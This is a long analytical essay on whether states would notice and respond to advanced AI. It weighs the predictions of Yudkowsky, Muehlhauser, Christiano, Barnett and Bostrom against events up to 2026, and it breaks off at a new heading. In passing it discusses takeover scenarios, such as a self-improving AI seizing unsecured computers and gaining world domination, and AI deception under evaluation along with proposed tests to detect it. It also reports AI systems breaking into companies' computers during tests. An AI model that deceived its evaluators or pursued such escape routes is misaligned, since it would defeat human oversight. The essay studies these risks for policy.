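Alignment researchers argued about governments mostly between 2009 and 2020, before any state had a binding rule on advanced AI. Those who expected little from governments made different predictions, though they often sounded as if they agreed. Yudkowsky expected most of society to go on not noticing. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director in 2014, expected officials to notice and then fail to work together. A more hopeful group, including Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, expected officials to notice and largely cope.

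The argument that states would stay passive has three premises: that institutions will not notice visible progress in AI, that those that do will respond badly, and that their response will come too late. Each premise can be true or false independently of the others, and the evidence for each differs as of December 2026.

### Whether visible progress would register

Yudkowsky distrusted any forecast that an event would make everyone recognise the truth, such as the forecast that everyone would realise real AI was coming and start to take its safety seriously as AI improved. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Will AGI surprise the world?*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that most people would instead see the latest breakthrough as "the same sort of press release" as Deep Blue's chess victory or IBM Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. People who already talked about robot overlords would go on doing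 so, people who feared unemployment would use the news to promote a basic income or whatever else they already favoured, and the group that cared about Friendly AI would stay tiny.

One reader replied that educated people would have little trouble telling Watson apart from an AI that was disrupting the economy. If so, the projection holds only if AI jumps from harmless to overwhelming. Yudkowsky expected such a jump, with a small team building AGI out of public view, so his projection was consistent with his other beliefs but depended on them.

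In 2017 he gave the argument a psychological basis in his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". The essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires while smoke poured into the room. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm and takes everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

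Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge, since everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people walk out without looking foolish. He predicted that nothing would do the same for AGI until somebody had a running AGI, and that every earlier sign would be open to argument.

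Part of his evidence was that even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Everyone outside the leading project knows less than the people in it and will be more surprised.

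Yudkowsky also doubted that experts based their forecasts of AGI on any model of how the field would develop. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation within 121 years. Other researchers, asked about every task instead, gave an even chance within 44 years. At one conference, after a panel of eminent researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a score of 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which the best result was then between 50 and 60 per cent. Within months, a new result reached up to 70 per cent.

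The last step, which he called the law of continued failure, was that an institution incompetent enough to ignore a large danger for years will not suddenly become competent when another warning arrives. This step matters most for the passivity assumption because it extends the argument from embarrassed individuals to governments. It is also the least developed. Most of the essay addresses AI researchers who wanted to put off alignment work until AGI was closer, and comparatively little of it is about states.

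Grace (2021), who runs AI Impacts, agreed with about half of the essay but thought it was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the people sitting among actors still stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all in the restaurant, where customers had been reluctant to leave their meals.

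Grace suggested that fire alarms get people out of buildings mostly because they wake sleepers, because the noise is unbearable, or because someone in authority will be angry with anyone who stays. They also give nervous people something to point to besides their own fear. All of these effects come in degrees, so she expected embarrassment to slow the growth of concern without stopping it. For example, one person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried depending on what they find.

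Grace's examples were dangers that societies began to address without any single alarm. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led several countries to ban CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, but only after a smaller group had become worried and investigated. A few scientists' unease about genetic engineering led to the Asilomar conference on its risks, although some colleagues opposed them to the end. Grace also pointed out that people build fire alarms. When someone like Stephen Hawking calls AI a problem, others can say so without embarrassment, so his statement is closer to an alarm than any technical feat.

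Events have gone much as Grace described. ChatGPT gave worried people an example to cite, and the extinction statement of May 2023 let officials raise the subject by citing the heads of AI companies. Yudkowsky's own institute conceded that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected, and called their responses "pretty reasonable" (MIRI, 2024). An article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a Senate forum in 2023, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. MIRI's chief executive, who was there, would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

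The group that cares about AI is also no longer tiny. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 per cent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI.

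Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that no event would settle the matter for everyone, has held up better. Many policy people in Washington still doubted AGI in 2024, and Trump still dismissed the fear of extinction in September 2026. But governments acted without waiting for agreement, and the fire alarm argument gives no reason to expect that they would. They also blamed AI more readily than some people had predicted. *AI fire alarm scenarios*, a list of events that might cause general alarm, gave a 60 per cent chance that malware would cause major damage without the alarm focusing on AI, because people would mostly blame the humans who wrote it. But in June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models because of what hackers might do with them.

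The premise that states would not notice AI progress is therefore false. It would have been more accurate to say that they would not understand it, since their understanding came late and unevenly. The 2016 White House report had combined such understanding with a decision to do almost nothing.

### Whether officials who noticed would respond well

In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, to study how policymakers had handled comparable problems in the past. He and the institute settled on six features that would make a case informative:

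- the threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time;
- the world has very little experience of it;
- a good outcome may require difficult global coordination;
- preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance;
- policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem;
- failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* found that most of the cases were poor matches for AGI. Climate change mainly harms poor people in poor countries, so the officials who fail to prevent it do not expect to suffer much themselves. Solar storms can damage satellites and power grids, but even the highest estimate of the expected loss is $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over fifty years. The 2008 financial crisis cost far more, about $13 trillion for Americans alone. International coordination succeeded in eradicating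 smallpox in 1979, but people had known about the disease for millennia.

The financial crisis was a better match. Sinick relied on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. The crisis hurt most businesses and workers, apparently including many people in power, yet those in power did not see it coming and prevent it. Sinick found two causes that might also apply to AI. Officials such as Lawrence Summers were overconfident and ignored the regulator Brooksley Born when she warned about excessive borrowing. Some risks were also outside the remit of every existing agency, so everyone could treat them as somebody else's job. He concluded that the crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would handle AI successfully.

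That is a weak conclusion, and MIRI published the work as initial findings, saying that it could not yet answer its main question with any confidence. Sinick also looked briefly at other cases, which gave mixed evidence. He thought that even a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis would count against the leaders involved, since they had strong personal reasons to avoid war. But policymakers may have dealt with CFCs surprisingly quickly.

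Sinick himself was an optimist, and *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions Muehlhauser compiled with two MIRI interns, includes his reasons. He pointed out that countries had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons but used only two, that information about AI's dangers was spreading, and that even people who care nothing for the distant future have a motive to prevent a catastrophe because they do not want to die in one. He also believed that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, which is hard to reconcile with his account of 2008.

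MIRI had listed pandemics among the cases to study later. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, used it to test the hope that a slow takeoff would give institutions time to respond. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Under this definition, people would see enormous changes from AI before the most extreme ones.

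In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered governments the same advantages and that most had wasted them. They had experience with SARS, but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. They had years of expert warnings, and Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment while the virus spread in China. They could have agreed early that the problem was serious, but many people were still comparing it to flu in March 2020. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

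Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the comparison with the pandemic was too pessimistic. Most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for AI if they had years to decide. Governments can also stop a company from deploying a dangerous AI system, whereas they cannot stop a new virus from arising. Shah had also suggested that governments did badly because they faced so many new problems in the pandemic, but he withdrew this excuse after another reader objected that they had failed at familiar tasks as well.

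Others disputed which kind of takeoff the pandemic resembled. The virus became a worldwide crisis in a few months, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would be doing visible economic work for years beforehand. Krakovna partly accepted this objection. She thought the scramble of 2020 was most like a takeoff lasting months, and the lack of preparation before 2020 was the better guide to a slow takeoff.

She later added examples from the following two years. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas, and Britain and Canada imposed travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading in both countries. Still, she believed governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Small AI disasters might likewise give institutions some practice, at least in responding to warnings like those they have already seen.

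The pandemic is decent evidence that governments neglect cheap precautions, but poor evidence about rivalry, because no country expected an advantage from having the virus first. Muehlhauser and the economist James Miller saw rivalry as the main problem. Muehlhauser predicted that officials and industry leaders would generally know AGI was coming, but would be unable to pay for the necessary work or coordinate well enough, because AGI encourages arms races.

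Miller's version, which *Elites and AI* quotes from his book *Singularity Rising*, imagines the American and Chinese militaries each choosing whether to build superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Hurrying makes a country more likely to win, but it also raises the chance that the AI destroys everyone. If the two promised each other to go slowly, each would still be tempted to cheat, and each would also hurry if it expected the other to cheat. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely", but did not explain why.

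Whether the dilemma arises depends on how dangerous each side thinks haste is. Suppose that a country values winning at 100, losing at 0 and human extinction at −1,000. Going slowly is safe, and haste carries a probability *p* of extinction. If both countries go slowly, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected value is 50. A country that speeds up alone wins unless it causes extinction, so its expected value is 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. Speeding up alone is therefore better than going slowly only if *p* is below about 4.5 per cent.

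Above that level, a country would go slowly if it trusted its rival to do the same. If it expected the rival to hurry, it would hurry too, because the rival's haste would endanger it anyway and hurrying would at least give it a chance of winning. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Governments that think the risk is tiny will race whatever they promise, while those that are properly frightened could settle into either caution or a race, depending on whether each can check on the other.

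A warning can also make a state speed up. The United States saw a danger when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and it responded competently by trying to get ahead. Within a year, Congress passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

So far, the record mostly supports the people who worried about rivalry. The American chip controls restrained only a rival, and the White House wanted new models kept even from British testers. A reader of Muehlhauser's 2014 post suggested that if Elon Musk and Peter Thiel became convinced that everyone would die without a certain policy, they would probably get it enacted. Musk was already worried about AI then, but in May 2026 he lobbied Trump against a longer review of new models.

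The record also counts against the broader claim that institutions fail. The EU wrote duties for general-purpose models into law within about eighteen months of ChatGPT's release, and the US government restricted a model within days of its launch. Both actions would have been hard to predict from how health ministries behaved in February 2020. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, predicted during the COVID-19 debate that AI would become a partisan issue and that a dangerous system would easily find human allies to obstruct a response. AI has become political, but the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and a poll result of 91 per cent leaves little room for a party split over the principle of regulation.

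### Whether the response would come in time

Officials might notice AI, understand the danger and agree on what to do, but still act too late. Dai expected something like this even if AI capability and AI safety both advanced steadily. In a passage that *Elites and AI* quotes, he wrote that some system would eventually become intelligent enough to escape control. He thought mainstream elites might make a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down and look for control methods for stronger systems, but would probably start too late to make a difference.

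One reason to expect a late start is that control methods may work well at first. People can reward or punish an AI of roughly human ability, trade with it, or bind it with laws. A far more capable AI might get round all of these methods, but until then their success would reassure officials, and the search for better ones would not seem urgent.

Christiano expected the opposite. In his main scenario, it becomes fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI will match people across the board. Researchers move into more relevant work, and governments grow more concerned. Each control problem is slightly harder and has slightly larger consequences than the one before, so people always have recent practice. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix these problems, since the value of a powerful system depends on being able to direct it. But Christiano also listed ways this could go wrong.

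The disagreement depends on whether dangerous failures grow gradually. If they do, people can learn from each one before the next. If an AI can recognise that it is too weak to succeed and behaves well until it is strong enough, there may be no smaller failure to learn from. The incidents of 2026, in which AI systems broke into outside companies' computers during tests, are the kind of intermediate failure that Christiano's scenario includes. People noticed them, and the incidents added to the political pressure that autumn, but the incidents cannot show that a more capable system would fail as visibly.

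In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, from December 2014, Muehlhauser wrote that research on AI risk might have reached the stage of CFC research in 1980, or of climate research in 1975. The two comparisons imply very different timetables. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, in 1987, seven years after the first date. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, fifteen years after the second, and a strong scientific consensus that people were warming the planet took until about 2001 to form.

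Twelve years after Muehlhauser wrote, governments have signed the Bletchley Declaration and the EU has imposed duties on AI developers, but no treaty limits the development of AI. Governments have therefore responded more slowly than they did to ozone depletion, though official concern has grown faster than it did over climate change. Muehlhauser had expected concern about AGI to grow more slowly than concern about the climate, because AGI is harder to forecast than warming and raises more awkward philosophical questions.

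Even if states respond faster to AI than they did to climate change, they may still be too slow. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years, or about 2032. If most of the SAFE AI Act's measures took effect in mid-2029, that would leave about three years before AGI on the median estimate and no time on the shorter ones. Newsweek reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, told CNN that people in Congress were beginning to wake up, and that the question was whether they would do so fast enough.

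Legislators can move quickly once they take up an issue. The main House proposal of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three leading bills of December would override a stronger state law, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. Yet bills take longer to pass than to write. One of the stalled House bills that Saxena followed would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. The premise that states will respond too late has been neither refuted nor confirmed, and it matters more to the passivity assumption than the other two premises do.

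### Sleepwalk bias and the "inattentive humanity"

In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert questioned the way of thinking behind the pessimists' premises. He coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how far people will act to avert a disaster they can see coming. His examples included Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, the widespread prediction of chaos when computers misread the date in 2000, and repeated forecasts that some essential resource was about to run out. Schubert argued that in most of these cases inaction could have led to catastrophe, but people worked hard to prevent it.

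He suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. "There will be a flood" may mean that the speaker would bet on a flood, or that there will be one unless somebody repairs the wall. The warning gets less attention if it includes the condition, because everyone assumes that somebody will do the repair. Forecasters therefore have a reason to sound more certain of disaster than they are, and if their forecast succeeds, people prevent the disaster.

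Readers replied by citing disasters that people had foreseen but failed to stop, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. One reader pointed out that a fair test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which nobody had. The idea is also hard to apply to extinction, because any species that can look back over its history has survived so far, so people cannot tell from their own survival whether they were skilful or lucky.

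Schubert's claim was modest enough that most of these objections do not refute it. He proposed the bias as one reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, which other reasons might outweigh, and he did not deny that societies sometimes sleepwalk. He warned against using the bias as an excuse to do less about extinction risks. He also allowed that people who study such risks professionally might have corrected for it, or overcorrected.

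In late 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, applied a similar criticism directly to alignment. He wrote that many stories about AI risk rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which society ignores the danger and passes no serious safety rules unless a few researchers change the course of events by themselves. One of his examples was a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn, another alignment researcher, in which somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets the news as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people would be far more frightened by the virus than by a familiar kind of accident like an oil spill, because the virus would come from a poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year.

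Barnett's evidence was the burst of activity in 2023: Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit, the extinction statement, and hearings in Congress. This happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He expected the activity to continue because people think ahead and often listen to experts, because AI would improve visibly over years, and because people naturally care about not being killed. He thought governments would probably tighten their rules as systems became stronger.

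He then made a forecast that events can test. He had asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, which safety policies he still did not expect governments to adopt, and Habryka named tests that a deceptive AI could not fool. A deceptive model behaves well while people are examining it and pursues other aims later. Barnett put the chance at 60 to 90 per cent that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to:

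- test the model in a realistic simulation;
- alter its internal settings at random, as if getting it drunk, and then question it;
- have a second model check its answers for lies;
- examine its internal workings for hidden motives;
- make many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one exposes the others.

Barnett did not claim that any of these would be foolproof. A country could do everything he forecast and still fail to catch a deceptive system.

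Barnett's argument did badly in its first test, when Trump revoked Biden's order and federal policy moved away from regulation for most of 2025. Policy has since moved back towards Barnett's view, and the evaluations proposed in the three bills of December 2026 could include tests for deception. His forecast has eight years left and looks reasonable, but no federal rule yet requires anything on his list.

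Barnett worried more that governments would regulate AI clumsily than that they would ignore it. He cited the US copyright law of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the copying itself was lawful. Some people blame that law for discouraging cryptography research. He therefore urged people concerned about AI to work on the quality of regulation and on problems that society would not solve by default. Security experts criticised the restriction on Fable 5 as unfounded, which partly supports his concern.

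### The three forecasts in December 2026

The disagreements above reduce to three forecasts of how states would behave.

| Forecast | Who made it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States will not notice advanced AI | Yudkowsky | Wrong about attention, and increasingly wrong about understanding |
| States will notice but fail to coordinate | Muehlhauser, Miller | The closest match so far |
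| States will notice and largely cope | Christiano, Sinick, Barnett | Right that they would notice; no proof yet that they can cope |

Every year without an agreement counts as a success for the middle forecast. This is unfair to the optimists, whose forecast requires states to do something difficult that may take more time. A limit on training that the United States and China could both verify would be strong evidence against Muehlhauser and Miller. The declarations and voluntary pledges made so far are not strong evidence against them, because a government can join all of them and still race.

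All of this evidence comes from a period when AI improved in public, through a series of products that officials could try themselves. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about a sudden takeoff, and Muehlhauser, who expected more warning, still thought there was a real chance that AGI would appear "out of nowhere". Even an official who follows AI closely could miss a system that became dangerous inside one company over a few weeks. The proposal to station government evaluators inside the companies is meant to address this risk, but it is still a draft.

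No government has had to respond to an AI disaster. The American restrictions of June 2026 were a precaution, and the break-ins that year happened during tests. Schubert's argument about frightening new technologies implies a strong reaction to a real catastrophe, but that reaction could be a race, as it was after Sputnik.

The optimists' forecast also depends on states giving up a large advantage for the sake of safety, which no state has yet tried. The rules adopted so far have required governments to give up little. A harder case would be a model that a country's armed forces want but its own evaluators consider unsafe, while its leaders believe a rival is about to finish a similar one.

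## The small private project that wins alone

Yudkowsky expected little of governments, and he also expected AGI to come from a few programmers working out of public view. They would build a machine that could improve itself, and it would overtake the rest of the world before any official had a reason to look. In this scenario the competence of states hardly matters, because even a competent government would notice too late to respond.

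### A brain in a box in a basement

Yudkowsky defended this picture against Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, huge increase in an AI's abilities. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky summed up the scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement".

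The scenario starts with a team much like the small AGI projects of the time. The team finds some deep insights into how intelligence works, combines them with published research, and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten such insights were still missing. He based this partly on the fact that people have only about 30,000 genes for the whole body, so he thought the design of the brain could not be all that complicated.

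The AI then starts to work on itself. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total return rises by $10 each year. If the owner buys more bonds with every payment, each year's return depends on everything accumulated so far, and the owner's wealth grows exponentially. People have used their brains to produce more and more knowledge, but they have never been able to redesign their brains. An AI that rewrote its own code would be improving its ability to make further improvements.

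Yudkowsky thought these equations were too simple to forecast a real AI, but he drew the looser conclusion that a process that feeds on its own output will usually either die out or explode, as a nuclear chain reaction does. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each one produces 0.9994 new ones, only two or three are left after 10,000 rounds. If each neutron produces 1.0006 instead, there are about 400,000.

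Some self-improving programs had already improved for a while and then stalled, including AI researcher Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which could modify its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought that extra hardware might push a slow AI over the threshold. He imagined one that ran on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the changes it planned. Without any new ideas, it might get thousands of times as much computing power by taking over poorly protected computers across the internet or finding a legal way to rent them.

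Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. An audience member at Jane Street objected that even a brilliant machine would have to deal with stock exchanges, mines and tank factories at human speed. Yudkowsky answered that it could build its own infrastructure. For example, it might work out how to design proteins, email the DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, and receive the proteins 72 hours later.

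Early in the 2008 exchange, Hanson listed government antitrust action among the factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added that an outside force might try to limit a competitor's power, and that its success would depend on how well it monitored and how quickly it enforced. But he described this as something other people focused on. He emphasized how fast a project's output could feed back into its abilities, and he didn't argue that states would fail to limit its power.

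### Hanson's objections

Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, and that the change could be very fast, but he doubted that it would start in one place. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company with a business plan that few investors would believe. It would improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the results to itself until it could take over most industries.

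The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team was decades ahead of almost everyone, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

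Hanson also looked at the three times economic growth had sped up most, which were the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. The first farmers did less well, since roughly half of the later farming population descended from them and the rest from neighbours who copied them. Britain and the rest of northern Europe gained a lot from industry, but they needed trading partners and could not stop others from imitating them. Hanson thought the advantage of going first had shrunk because information leaked more easily, and he expected that trend to continue.

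His other objection was that a mind's power depends largely on what it knows, and an AI with an elegant design would still lack the vast stock of knowledge that people share. He compared minds to cities. A planner could build a city in the desert with better roads than New York's, but few people would move there, because most of New York's value lies in the millions of people already living and working in it. Lenat had concluded that Eurisko stalled because it knew too little. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had since spent many years feeding facts into a second program, Cyc, which had not taken off either.

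Hanson thought the scenario unlikely, but he told the Jane Street audience that somebody ought to be working on it and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. Whether a project can win alone matters for policy, because one that depends on suppliers, customers and borrowed ideas leaves many traces and gives a state many ways to interfere.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the end of this scenario a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*, meaning that a project has enough technology and other strengths for complete world domination. This includes domination over states, so a project that a government could still shut down does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

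Readers tested the idea in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group that Katja Grace ran in 2014. One cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men with better weapons defeated empires of millions. Others pointed out that the Spaniards also had local allies and brought diseases to which the population had no immunity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, added some years afterwards that an AI could have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

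Another suggestion was the Manhattan Project. The United States might have dominated the world in 1945 if it had been willing to drop its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities. One reader doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace noted that even if the United States could have dominated the world, the small group that built the bomb could not have.

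Christiano argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Even a ten-thousandfold gain would give it only a modest share of world output. He thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's. But if the ability to do AI research suddenly became almost the only valuable resource, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He therefore expected states to act against a dominant firm unless its rise was fast and took them by surprise.

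### What Bostrom expected of governments

In the best-known book on the subject, Bostrom asked whether national or international authorities would see an intelligence explosion coming, rather than assuming that states would stay passive. He observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, and attributed this to the widespread belief that superintelligence was a long way off.

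He expected their behaviour to change once many prestigious scientists thought that superintelligence might be close. The major agencies would then probably start to monitor the groups and individuals involved. A project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized", and political leaders might regulate or outlaw civilian work if they took the risk seriously.

Bostrom thought an agency could track the leading project fairly easily by watching the few best-funded projects. Preventing all unauthorised work would be much harder, since small groups and lone researchers can also make some progress. He thought AI would be harder to monitor than brain emulation, which needs expensive equipment, because AI research "requires only a personal computer" and some of the theory needs only pen and paper. But agencies could still identify most of the capable people with a long-standing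 interest in AGI.

In *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) quoted these passages and criticised them from the opposite direction. He found them politically naive, partly because they treat technology firms as if they were not already tied to the national security system. Bostrom's expectations have held up better than this criticism suggests. He was about right on monitoring, but too quick to expect a government takeover. Scientists' opinions shifted in 2023, and by June 2026 the director of the NSA had the job of deciding which models were capable enough for special treatment. No government had nationalised a leading developer by December 2026, although Trump had talked about a public stake in AI companies.

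### MIRI's plan, its mathematics and its secrecy

If a small team could win alone, an organisation as small as MIRI might do it. In its early years, MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself. Yudkowsky explained why in a video that was online by 2011: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

This plan has the clearest link to expectations about states. The institute's 2010 paper cited the difficulty of enforcing a restrictive treaty as a reason to make Friendly AI its main approach. In a 2013 conversation about strategy with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, so MIRI's mission was to handle it. He included governments in that judgement only by implication. He had just as little hope of persuading a future AGI company to adopt MIRI's results, so he distrusted almost everybody outside a small community.

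The plan was already becoming more conditional. Early in 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed to reword the institute's legal purpose so that it would build a superintelligence only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary. Around 2015 or 2016 the goal also changed from an AI that would look after the world's future to a limited AI for one task.

MIRI's published reasons for moving from outreach to mathematics were more ordinary than a loss of hope in the public and governments. In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) doubted that more publicity would add much, and noted that FHI and a new centre at Cambridge had the prestige of famous universities. According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI had already provisionally decided to cut outreach in mid-2012, when another organisation offered to buy its annual conference.

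The case for mathematics was mainly practical. A workshop cost about $5,000, and a mathematician could understand a clearly stated problem without first accepting MIRI's views about the future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. By contrast, very few people could do good "strategic research", MIRI's term for work on how technologies would develop and which interventions would help.

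None of these reasons concerns states, but any study of governments would have counted as strategic research, so it became a lower priority too. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most of MIRI's strategic research to FHI and others. MIRI was also still undecided about officials, since in 2013 it had also commissioned Sinick's study of how policymakers would handle AGI.

MIRI decided in 2018 to stop publishing most of its research mainly so that it could work faster, though the decision looks even more like part of the basement scenario. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about concepts such as "optimization", and Soares compared its results to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday,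 which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations.

Soares also feared helping people build more powerful AI. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of a discovery that would be safe to share, because it tracks the rounding errors in a calculation without making the calculation faster. His contrasting example was probability theory, which does not by itself recognise a picture of a cat but was central to the invention of programs that do. He could not tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to judge the danger of an idea before having it.

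Soares also listed the costs, including fewer recruits, less outside criticism and more difficulty raising money. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that the experiment would at least show others where such a policy leads. OpenAI itself expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

Soares did not mention governments as a reason for secrecy, either as a threat or as a body too slow to help. He wrote that the results might one day go to other closed research groups, the general public, or an AI project with good security and a commitment to the common good, but he did not list states. MIRI also thought that any AGI project fit to succeed would need strong security and closed research. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that this was MIRI's view of what humanity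 probably needed, not a plan for MIRI to carry out.

The evidence therefore supports a link between the original plan and expectations about states, but a much weaker link for the two later decisions. The plan and both decisions fitted a world in which a small group could decide the outcome.

### From basements to data centres

The idea that a small private project could win alone has aged badly, as SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training costs suggests. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom whose predictions were better*, a later attempt to score the debate, one reader said that computing power had mattered far more than Yudkowsky's view implied. Yudkowsky himself later wrote that AI had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued it would. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his forecast, though he had been wrong about the route AI would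 take.

Projects this large cannot be kept secret. In November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Anthropic went public the same month in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever, and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported. Officials can read companies' accounts to learn which ones might build AGI. The US government has been interested in AI chips since at least 2022, when it imposed export controls on them.

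Foreign states are watching too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI developers, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all of the leading laboratories, and that they are open to sabotage as well as spying. Even if the first claim is exaggerated, an American company would be unwise to count on going unnoticed by Chinese intelligence.

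Some researchers still think a small private project could build superintelligence alone. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes describes the old scenario, in which a small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. He believes superintelligence depends more on ideas than on chips. If he is right, today's large models are a poor guide to it, and a government that watched only data centres would be watching the wrong thing. This can't be ruled out, since the human brain runs on less power than a light bulb. But the AI systems that have made the most progress since 2011 were expensive to build, and each made the small-project scenario look a little less likely.

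### Secrecy inside a large company

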